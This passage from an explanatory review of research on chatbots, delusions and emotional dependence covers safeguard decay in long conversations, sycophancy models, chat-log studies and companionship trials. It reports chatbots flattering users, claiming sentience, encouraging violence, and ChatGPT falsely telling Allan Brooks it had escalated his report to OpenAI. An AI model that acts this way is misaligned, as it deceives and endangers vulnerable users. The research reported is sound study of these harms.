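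Most of these models became more careful or stayed as careless as they started, so their safeguards did not appear to weaken steadily. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that pattern. Each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, although the man's messages kept getting worse. Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model, and 30 turns is short compared with the conversations in the chat logs.

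### Changed beliefs

Context can also change what a model says or does in conversations unrelated to mental illness. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They use "belief" to mean what a model states or does, without claiming that it has an inner conviction.

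After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases. Reading alone had a weaker effect. After long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

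A model that changes its position does not always become less safe. On each safety question, one model was willing to help and the other refused, and Claude's refusals sometimes persuaded its opponent that a request was harmful. The study is therefore stronger evidence that positions are easy to move than that safeguards decay. Its models were also arguing with an opponent that was trying to win, while a user in distress may not be trying to persuade the chatbot of anything.

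Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The models' stated views shifted early and then levelled off, but their behaviour, measured by the actions they chose in a task, kept changing as the exchange went on. A developer who periodically asked a model whether it still held its original views might therefore see a stable answer while its behaviour was still changing.

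The researchers also tried to find which part of a text changed the model's answer. They blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political question, up to 200 at a time, and the model's position still shifted. Giving it only those sentences did not reliably reproduce the effect. They conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than its specific facts, but say the underlying mechanism remains unclear. The test covered two models, six texts and ten questions, so the conclusion about framing is tentative.

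### Why a long history might weaken a safeguard

One explanation is that early instructions lose their influence. When a model writes, it weighs all the text in its context through a process called attention. A 500-token system prompt is half of a 1,000-token context but less than 2% of a 30,000-token one. Its influence doesn't have to shrink in proportion, since a model can attend strongly to a short passage. But *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that models given a character in the system prompt departed from it within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declined.

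That is reasonable evidence for instructions in a system prompt, but most safeguards come from training rather than from text in the context whose influence could fade. Nicholls and colleagues supplied no system prompt of their own, and GPT-4o still deteriorated. Fading instructions therefore can't explain the decline they measured, though they could add to it in a finished product. Repeating the instructions during a conversation would be one way to test this. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues designed a 12-turn comparison of regular reminders, a single safety instruction and no intervention. The pilot's 27 conversations are too few to settle the question.

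The model may also continue the pattern of its own earlier replies, the tendency that Anthropic compared to steering a moving ship. This tendency may come from in-context learning, which lets a model see two examples of a format and produce a third in the same style. Forty replies that treat a delusion as fact could act as examples in the same way. Research on deliberate attempts to break safeguards also suggests that earlier text in a conversation can override safety training.

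The experiment with Lee is good evidence for this explanation. GPT-4o answered the same messages more dangerously when the transcript came first, and it adopted the name and vocabulary of the chatbot in it. When the researchers revealed that they were testing it and asked it to assess the conversation, GPT-4o defended replies that another model had written. But the transcript contains Lee's messages as well as the chatbot's, and either could have caused the change. A better test would keep the user's messages and replace the chatbot's replies with careful ones. Neither Nicholls and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues did this. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 improved when given the same transcript, which also shows that a model can read a bad pattern without continuing it.

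A third possibility is that the model drifts away from its trained character as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for this drift inside three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the activations of the model's ordinary assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

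Next, they had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user with a theory of AI sentience mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real."

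To test whether the drift caused such replies, Lu and colleagues prevented it, using a method called activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

In this formula, *h* is the activations at one layer of the model, *v* is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along that axis. If the position is below the floor *τ*, the formula adds just enough to raise it to the floor; otherwise the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI sentience with the same user messages and the cap in place, Qwen no longer reinforced the delusion. The cap did not noticeably reduce the models' scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and similar abilities.

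Changing the internal state changed the replies, which is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. The evidence for a link to length is weaker. A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest user message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation. The same message explained only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The model therefore seems to respond to the current topic rather than move further along the axis with each turn. Long personal conversations tend to reach emotional disclosures and questions about the chatbot's nature, whereas practical requests kept the models near the assistant end. The users were simulated, the conversations were short, and none of the models was among the most capable available, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

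The last explanation is that safety training contains too few long conversations. If almost every example is a single alarming message followed by a good reply, the model has rarely been trained to give that reply after 200 turns about something else. Sterna and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that safety training and testing often use isolated messages.

This explanation would fit OpenAI's own statement that parts of the safety training may degrade in long exchanges. It would also help explain why models differ so much on the same transcript, since their developers trained them differently. But the companies have not published how long their safety training conversations are. A developer could test this directly by training two copies of a model identically except for the length of those conversations, though an outsider mostly can't. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the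 explanation is plausible but nearly untested.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes relevant to some of these explanations. It had revised its policies and trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge gradually within a conversation. It had also added safety summaries, short notes that carry such signs into later conversations. For example, a user might hint on Monday that he wants to hurt someone, then open a new chat on Thursday with a question that would seem harmless from anyone else. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes a factual note about Monday's conversation. ChatGPT can then use the note on Thursday and refuse the risky part of the request or try to calm the situation.

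OpenAI reports that in long single conversations the updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The summaries are meant to connect separate conversations, so these gains may come more from the new training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on danger spread over several conversations and reports improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

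These are internal figures, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, with four in ten still failing, or from 60% to 90%, with one in ten still failing. OpenAI also did not say how long the "long" conversations were or how many it used. It built them to be difficult, so the failure rate in everyday use is presumably lower, but the published percentages don't show by how much. They do suggest that the weakness was at least partly correctable, which slightly supports the explanation that training was the cause.

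OpenAI also checked the notes, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. A factual error in a note could make ChatGPT treat a user as dangerous or suicidal when he is neither. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

A note of this kind can restore a fact that the model would otherwise not have, such as last week's mention of suicide. It is less clear that the note would stop a model from continuing a bad pattern, since the old replies remain in the context. Outsiders can't easily check this with a test like DelusionEval, which sends its histories straight to the model and leaves out the product's memory systems. The May update covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI's announcement does not mention delusions, although a user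 in a delusional spiral may go for weeks without writing anything that sounds like an emergency.

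## How can a conversation reinforce a delusion?

Allan Brooks, the Canadian who believed for three weeks that he had found a world-changing equation, still had the whole conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read it all with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. The transcript is a good place to start because many accounts of these episodes rest on memory or a few screenshots.

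### Allan Brooks and his equation

Brooks was 47, lived in Toronto and had no psychiatric history. He first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments, according to an article by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that the episode lasted 21 days in May 2025 and that the model was GPT-4o. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours (Fortune, 2025), or about 14 hours a day.

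Brooks had doubts and repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real. It reassured him more than fifty times. Jutla and colleagues quote one of his questions, which began "You're not just hyping me up, right". The question was sensible, but he was asking the same chatbot whose claims he was trying to check.

He got out of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, a chatbot that had written none of the earlier replies. Fortune reports that the episode left him shaken, worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, and feeling betrayed by the technology.

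At the end of the conversation, Brooks tried to report what had happened, and ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely claimed to have escalated the conversation to OpenAI. When Brooks asked for proof, he got more of what Adler calls "false promises", according to Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but reading the exchange still made him begin to doubt his own expertise. The false claim may also have done some harm, since a user who thinks OpenAI is already reviewing his case has less reason to look for help elsewhere. Adler also told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect this kind of over-validation.

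Brooks's transcript shows that asking a chatbot for reassurance, even dozens of times, may not help. One transcript can't show how often chatbots reinforce delusions, or what Brooks would have believed without ChatGPT.

### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a loop in which the chatbot's habits and the user's reinforce each other. They argue that neither side's faults alone can explain these episodes.

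Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues deliberately left him out of a lunch, and he tells a chatbot. The chatbot is sycophantic, so it tends to validate his suspicion. He is likely to accept the answer because people give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe. The chatbot also writes just as fluently and confidently when it is wrong, so he can't judge its reliability from its tone. If he has come to see it as a friend who understands him, he has another reason to trust it.

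The user's next message expresses his suspicion with a little more certainty. The chatbot adapts to what he has written, so its next reply starts from this stronger version. He reads the reply as fresh support, although much of it repeats his own idea. If he is also talking less to other people, they have fewer chances to interrupt the process. Dohnány and colleagues borrow the phrase "single-person echo chamber" to describe the result.

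To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play the user and another play the chatbot. The simulated user began with the story about the lunch. The researchers gave the users different levels of paranoia and gave the chatbots six different personas, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (coefficient 0.374), and a more paranoid user message predicted a more paranoid chatbot message next (0.450), after allowing for each side's tendency to repeat its own previous level.

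This shows that two language models can make each other's output more paranoid. It is poor evidence about people, because the "user" was a language model and some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Two of them treat patients in UK mental health clinics and report seeing similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis or mania, though they give no numbers.

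The title of Dohnány and colleagues' paper refers to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to another close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that a chatbot cannot be the "insane" partner in such a pair, and that the comparison is more figurative than accurate. The latest diagnostic manuals have also dropped *folie à deux* as a separate diagnosis. These are good reasons to avoid the label, but neither is evidence against the feedback loop between user and chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues say they use a chatbot's "belief" as shorthand for its ability to play someone who holds that belief.

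### Why agreement feels like evidence

A small calculation shows how fast the loop could work on a user who is not especially gullible. Suppose she gives an idea a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the chatbot is one and a half times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreeing reply then multiplies her odds by 1.5:

odds after *n* replies = (1/99) × 1.5ⁿ

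After 12 replies her odds are about 1.3 to 1, so she gives the idea a 57% chance. After 20 replies she gives it 97%. If she asked as often as Brooks did and got 50 reassurances, her odds would exceed six million to one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the multiplier of 1.5 is wrong. A chatbot that always agrees is just as likely to agree with a false idea as with a true one, so the right multiplier is 1, and her belief should stay at 1% however often she asks. She has also counted the twelve replies as separate opinions, although each comes from the same model after it has read the previous ones. If the first reply did justify a multiplier of 1.5 and the other eleven only repeated it, her belief should have risen only to about 1.5%.

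*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a user can protect herself by reasoning properly about flattery.

### Misleading a perfect reasoner

In their model, a user wants to know whether something is true (*H* = 1) or false (*H* = 0), such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations it is always true, and she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

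1. The user states an opinion. If she currently gives *H* = 0 a 30% chance, she says "false" with a probability of 30%.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each one points to the right answer with a probability of 3/5 and to the wrong one with a probability of 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability 1 − *π* it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability *π* it is sycophantic, and makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
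4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

In simplified form, the last step is:

*p*new(*H*) ∝ *p*′(reply | *H*) × *p*old(*H*)

*p*′ is what the user thinks the bot would say if *H* were true or false. She always calculates correctly, but *p*′ can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues first consider a naive user, who thinks the bot is impartial. Each claim that points to the wrong answer multiplies the odds she gives that answer by (3/5)/(2/5), which is again 1.5.

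A "catastrophic delusional spiral" means that the user becomes at least 99% confident in the wrong answer within 100 rounds. If she starts from even odds, this takes 12 more claims for the wrong answer than for the right one, which multiply the odds by 1.5¹², or about 130. This almost never happens with an impartial bot, because three-fifths of the claims point to the truth and the chance of the right answer ever falling 12 claims behind is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%.

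The user ends up in a delusional spiral half the time when the bot is always sycophantic. The bot supports whatever she says instead of pushing a particular belief. That support makes her more likely to say it again, so an early lean in either direction tends to grow. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy (*π*). The rate of spirals rose with *π*, and even at *π* = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial bot. They cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

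Invented facts alone do not explain this. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It caused spirals too, but fewer, because its errors did not match what the user already thought.

The sycophantic bot still caused spirals, although fewer, when it was banned from saying anything false. It could choose between two facts, each with a 40% chance of supporting the user's wrong answer. The chance that at least one supported it was 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, so most of the true statements she heard after voicing that answer favored it. A chatbot that cites genuine sources could mislead a user in the same way by leaving out those that contradict her.

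### Suspecting flattery

In the last version of the model, an informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how sycophantic this one is (*π*). She starts by treating every value of *π* as equally likely, then infers *π* and *H* together as the conversation goes on.

The informed user does much better than the naive user, but spirals are still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when *π* is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that the rate falls, because she can recognize constant flattery. A bot that flatters only some of the time is harder to detect, and its occasional honest replies give her a reason to keep listening. With the bot that never lies, spirals are more common than with an impartial bot from *π* = 0.2 upwards. That bot misleads her more often than the one that makes things up, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

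This is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Probability theory limits how often the informed user can go wrong. If her assumptions about the bot are right, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her assumptions about the bot are wrong. So the large effect in the model comes from trusting a sycophantic bot, and a warning removes most of it. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increase can be small, but argue that even a small increase affects many people when a product has close to a billion users.

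They also claim that a perfect reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist. That isn't quite right, because a perfect reasoner uses all the evidence, including bad evidence. In this model, a stubborn person who gives a chatbot's opinion no weight could never spiral. Real users can also ask a friend or a mathematician, while the simulated user hears only from the bot. But real users also get tired, become attached and want the exciting answer to be true, which the model leaves out.

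The starting point of 50% is high for an outlandish idea. Chandra and colleagues report that a more sceptical start lowers the number of spirals throughout but does not change the pattern.

The model loosely fits what happened to real people. Transcripts show that both Brooks and Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was living in a false world, eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept talking to them anyway. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery grew sceptical, but others accepted it or even liked it. The Decoder mentions an experiment published in *Science* in which users preferred the bots that flattered them most. Better reasoning about evidence won't solve the problem for users who like being flattered.

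### Inside nineteen people's chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied what chatbots said to people who reported psychological harm. (Moore also led the work on DelusionEval, the replay test.) They had usable logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They found participants through the Human Line Project, a survey and journalists. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so the longer half contains more than nine-tenths of the messages. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o.

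The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each for one kind of behaviour by the user or the chatbot. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot messages that were sycophantic in some way | over 70% |
| Chatbot messages that gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
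| Chatbot messages that claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% |
| User messages that showed delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| **After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot:** | |
| acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% |
| discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% |
| encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |
| **After a user expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot:** | |
| acknowledged the feelings | 59.6% |
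| discouraged violence | 16.7% |
| encouraged or facilitated violence | 33.3% |

The first version of the paper gives conflicting figures. The share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic is over 80% in the introduction but over 70% in a chart, and the figure for encouraging violence is 17% in one place and a third in another. The table uses the figures that Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give on their website for the published conference version, which are "more than 70%" and 33.3%. The 17% may be an error, since it is also the rounded figure for *discouraging* violence.

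The sycophancy figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers defined sycophancy broadly. They included messages that summed up what the user had just said, which made up 36.3% of the chatbot's messages. Counsellors also do this to show that they are listening. But the researchers found that the chatbots often followed the summary by telling users that they were unique and that their ideas had enormous implications. One user was told that an idea of his was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The 37.5% figure for grand significance is therefore more worrying than the sycophancy figure.

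Claims of sentience appeared in all but one of the logs. In about half of the logs, the user's delusions were partly about conscious AI. A chatbot is an unusually bad source of advice on this subject, because a user who wonders whether ChatGPT is conscious may reasonably think it would know.

The responses to violent statements look worse than those to suicidal ones. In one log, a user believed an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. OpenAI had said it prioritised self-harm in its first protections, which could explain some of the difference. But there were only 69 suicidal statements and 82 violent ones, and a few users could account for many of them.

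Those two counts are also more reliable than most of the others, because two researchers checked every message the Gemini model had flagged. They kept 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Across a sample of 560 messages covering all the codes, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. A figure such as 21.2% is an estimate, because nobody checked all of the hundreds of thousands of chatbot messages by hand.

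### Romance and longer conversations

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The first version is again inconsistent about how many users expressed romantic interest, giving all 19 in one passage and 15 in another, while the website gives 15.

After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These figures mostly show that romance and claims of sentience tend to occur in long conversations, because the calculation compared messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through, when a long conversation has more left than a short one. Such messages might keep people talking,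 or long conversations might simply give these subjects more time to come up. Moore and colleagues mention both possibilities, and add that safeguards on these subjects may weaken over many turns.

### A sample chosen for harm

All 19 people were in the study because something had gone wrong, and every log contains delusions because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of them. The study therefore can't show what share of ChatGPT's users have such conversations.

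The study also has no comparison group. Suppose ChatGPT was sycophantic in 70% of its messages to everyone in early 2025, including millions of people who used it for recipes and spreadsheets and came to no harm. Sycophancy could still be dangerous to a few of them, but that rate wouldn't explain why these 19 people came to harm. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar people who used the same models as much and stayed well, which OpenAI has but most outside researchers don't.

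A comparison group would not settle everything either. A person who is already becoming ill may write more, steer the conversation towards strange subjects and draw stranger replies. The logs then look the same whether the chatbot caused the illness, made it worse or only went along with it. (How common the harm is, and how far chatbots cause it, is the subject of a later section.)

The logs do show that chatbots wrote these things to real people, many times and over long periods. If a chatbot encourages someone who is talking about killing people, that is a failure even if few users see it. The logs also let researchers compare parts of the same conversation, such as what a user writes just after the chatbot endorses a delusion and what they write at other times.

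### Who influences whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind on essentially the same logs, so it is a second analysis of these 19 people rather than separate evidence. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers wanted to know whether a delusional message makes later ones more likely, on either side. They allowed for four kinds of influence: the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each of them on their own later messages. For a message by the user, their equation is:

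log-odds of a delusional message = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

In this equation, *α* sets the user's normal log-odds. The quantity *z*₁ rises whenever the chatbot endorses a delusion and then fades with each turn, and *z*₂ rises and fades in the same way after the user's own delusional messages. The *β*s set how strongly *z*₁ and *z*₂ affect the log-odds. If new delusional messages arrive before the influence of the old ones has faded, their effects add up. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

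| Influence | Strength (*β*) | Turns until half has faded | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues first tested whether the chatbot influences the user or only echoes him. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their equation, it fitted the logs significantly worse. With 390,447 messages, even a weak influence would show up in such a test, so the effect sizes in the table are more informative than the test result.

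A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but most of the effect is gone within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts longer, though half of it still fades in less than one turn. A single bad reply therefore seems to matter little, and the influence builds up because the chatbot keeps giving bad replies.

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had the largest average, 1.09 on this scale. This means that its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional too. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, they raised the odds more than sevenfold. The user's influence on their own later messages was that strong only 2.8% of the time. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

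This finding changes the usual explanation, which mostly blames sycophancy. A chatbot that only agreed with the user would drop the delusion as soon as the user did. One that also stays consistent with its earlier replies may bring the subject back after the user has moved on. The finding fits the experiment with "Lee", where GPT-4o adopted the name and claims of the chatbot in the transcript. It may also help explain why Gemini could help Brooks when ChatGPT didn't, since Gemini hadn't written a million words to him that it had to stay consistent with. That is a guess from one case, and the two models differ in other ways.

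Mehta and colleagues measured "influence" by whether one message helps to predict a later one. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the first message caused the second, since something else could produce both. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on faster-than-light travel, the chatbot's delusional messages will come close together because of the subject, even if none of them causes the next. Some of the labels were also wrong. According to human raters, about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages that the model labelled delusional were not. The model also read the three previous messages when labelling each one, so one mistake might lead to another close by, which could be mistaken for influence.

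An experiment would give a clearer answer, but nobody can ethically try to make people delusional. Testing the chatbot's influence on itself, however, doesn't need a human subject. Researchers could make the comparison missing from the experiment with "Lee" by replacing the chatbot's delusional replies in these logs with careful ones.

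## How does emotional dependence on a chatbot develop?

Emotional dependence is hard to spot in a single reply, because the reply may be good. Suppose two people write "Rough day, can we talk?" and the chatbot gives both the same kind reply. One is on a night train and will tell her husband about her day in the morning. The other has sent the same message every night for six weeks and no longer answers his sister's calls. His case is worrying because of how his life has changed over those weeks, mostly outside the chat.

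Attachment, heavy use and impairment are easy to confuse. A translator who keeps ChatGPT open for eight hours a day is a heavy user, but may feel nothing for it. A widower who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every evening and would miss it is attached, and may be better off for talking to it. Neither seems impaired, since nothing suggests that their sleep, work or relationships are suffering. Researchers can measure time and attachment fairly easily, but they mostly have to ask people about impairment.

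### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In March 2025, seven months after OpenAI warned about emotional reliance in its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two connected studies of it. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million real conversations. To protect privacy, it used language models instead of people to check the conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

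The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users showed every sign more often, and some signs more than twice as often. But in a group of about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs, so they were not using ChatGPT for emotional support. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

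The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. Emotional signs stayed level or became less common for most of them, but increased for a small group. This is some evidence that power users don't generally become dependent. It doesn't explain the increase in the small group, which may be a response to the chatbot or to something else in the user's life, such as a divorce.

OpenAI also put a short survey on ChatGPT's website and received 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. People who called it a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the automated labels reflected real differences between users. The survey reached only people who used the website and chose to answer, so it may have missed some voice users, since voice mode was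 at first available only on phones.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial, in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished. Each participant agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and engaging voice. Each was also randomly assigned to one of three topic groups. One group received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the third could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

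Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The researchers then fitted an equation of this form to each outcome:

final score = *a* + *b* × (first score) + *c* × (version) + *d* × (topic) + *e* × (daily time) + error

They also adjusted for age and gender. The main results were:

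| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The last row attracts the most attention, but it is the only one that can't show cause, because nobody randomised how long people spent with ChatGPT. Those who spent longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and in less contact with other people, even after adjustment for their first scores. Heavier use might have caused this, but people whose month was going badly might equally have turned to the chatbot more.

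The differences between versions and topics are closer to causal evidence, because participants were assigned to them at random. But the version also changed how long people used ChatGPT. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.35. The equation compares voice and text users who spent the same amount of time. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice, but someone who typed for that long was a keener user than most of the text group. Part of the apparent advantage of voice could therefore come from comparing different kinds of people. The effect on time doesn't have this problem, but more than 60% of recruits didn't finish the study, which could distort any of the comparisons.

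All the effects were small, and average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. This was the first score for dependence, so the results miss any attachment that formed in the first few days. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month across the whole trial. But there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines.

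The two studies found opposite patterns for voice and text. In a preliminary analysis of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, text conversations were more emotional. Many people who want company probably choose voice, which makes it look more emotional unless researchers assign it at random. The comparison isn't exact, because the trial also set many of the topics and nearly 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Still, a link between heavy use and loneliness could easily be misleading for the same reason, since lonely people may choose to use chatbots more.

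### Wanting it more, liking it less

An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults each talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers changed the internal activations of an openly available Llama model:

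*h* ← *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's activations and *v* is a direction associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings, joking or showing personal interest in the user. The number *λ* sets the dose. At +1 the model acted very eager for a relationship, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five doses, a topic (personal matters or UK politics), and a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations.

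Relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points more engaging than formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the formal ones. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and that sadness grew over the month. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the finding in addiction research that people can want something more while enjoying it less.

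They then sorted participants by their individual trends. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of them, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. This isn't a diagnosis. Some participants with relationship-avoiding versions also fitted the pattern, so the effect of the chatbot's behaviour is the difference between the groups. One additional person fitted the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For relationship-seeking chatbots combined with personal topics, it was one additional person for every 11.

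A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later. The dose had no detectable effect on their interest in future AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious, but it changed both among the people who talked to the chatbot for four weeks. A developer who tested these versions only on first conversations would have missed both effects.

The experiment provides better evidence of attachment than of impairment. Relationship-seeking behaviour had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. Personal topics led to slightly worse emotional health than politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study as well as to a deepening bond.

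Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics raised "reliance" by about 9 points, while in the OpenAI and MIT trial they were associated with slightly less dependence. These results seem to conflict, but the studies used different measures and comparison groups. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and a conversation about your marriage gives you more to act on than one about tax policy.

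Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, around *λ* = 0.5, while the most eager version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like one given a dose of 0.28, so typical chatbots were already partway to that peak.

Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations mostly had no effect, which is surprising given OpenAI's early warning about memory. It did make participants see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. Participants with relationship-seeking versions tended to think the chatbot was tailoring its replies to them even when it had no memory of them.
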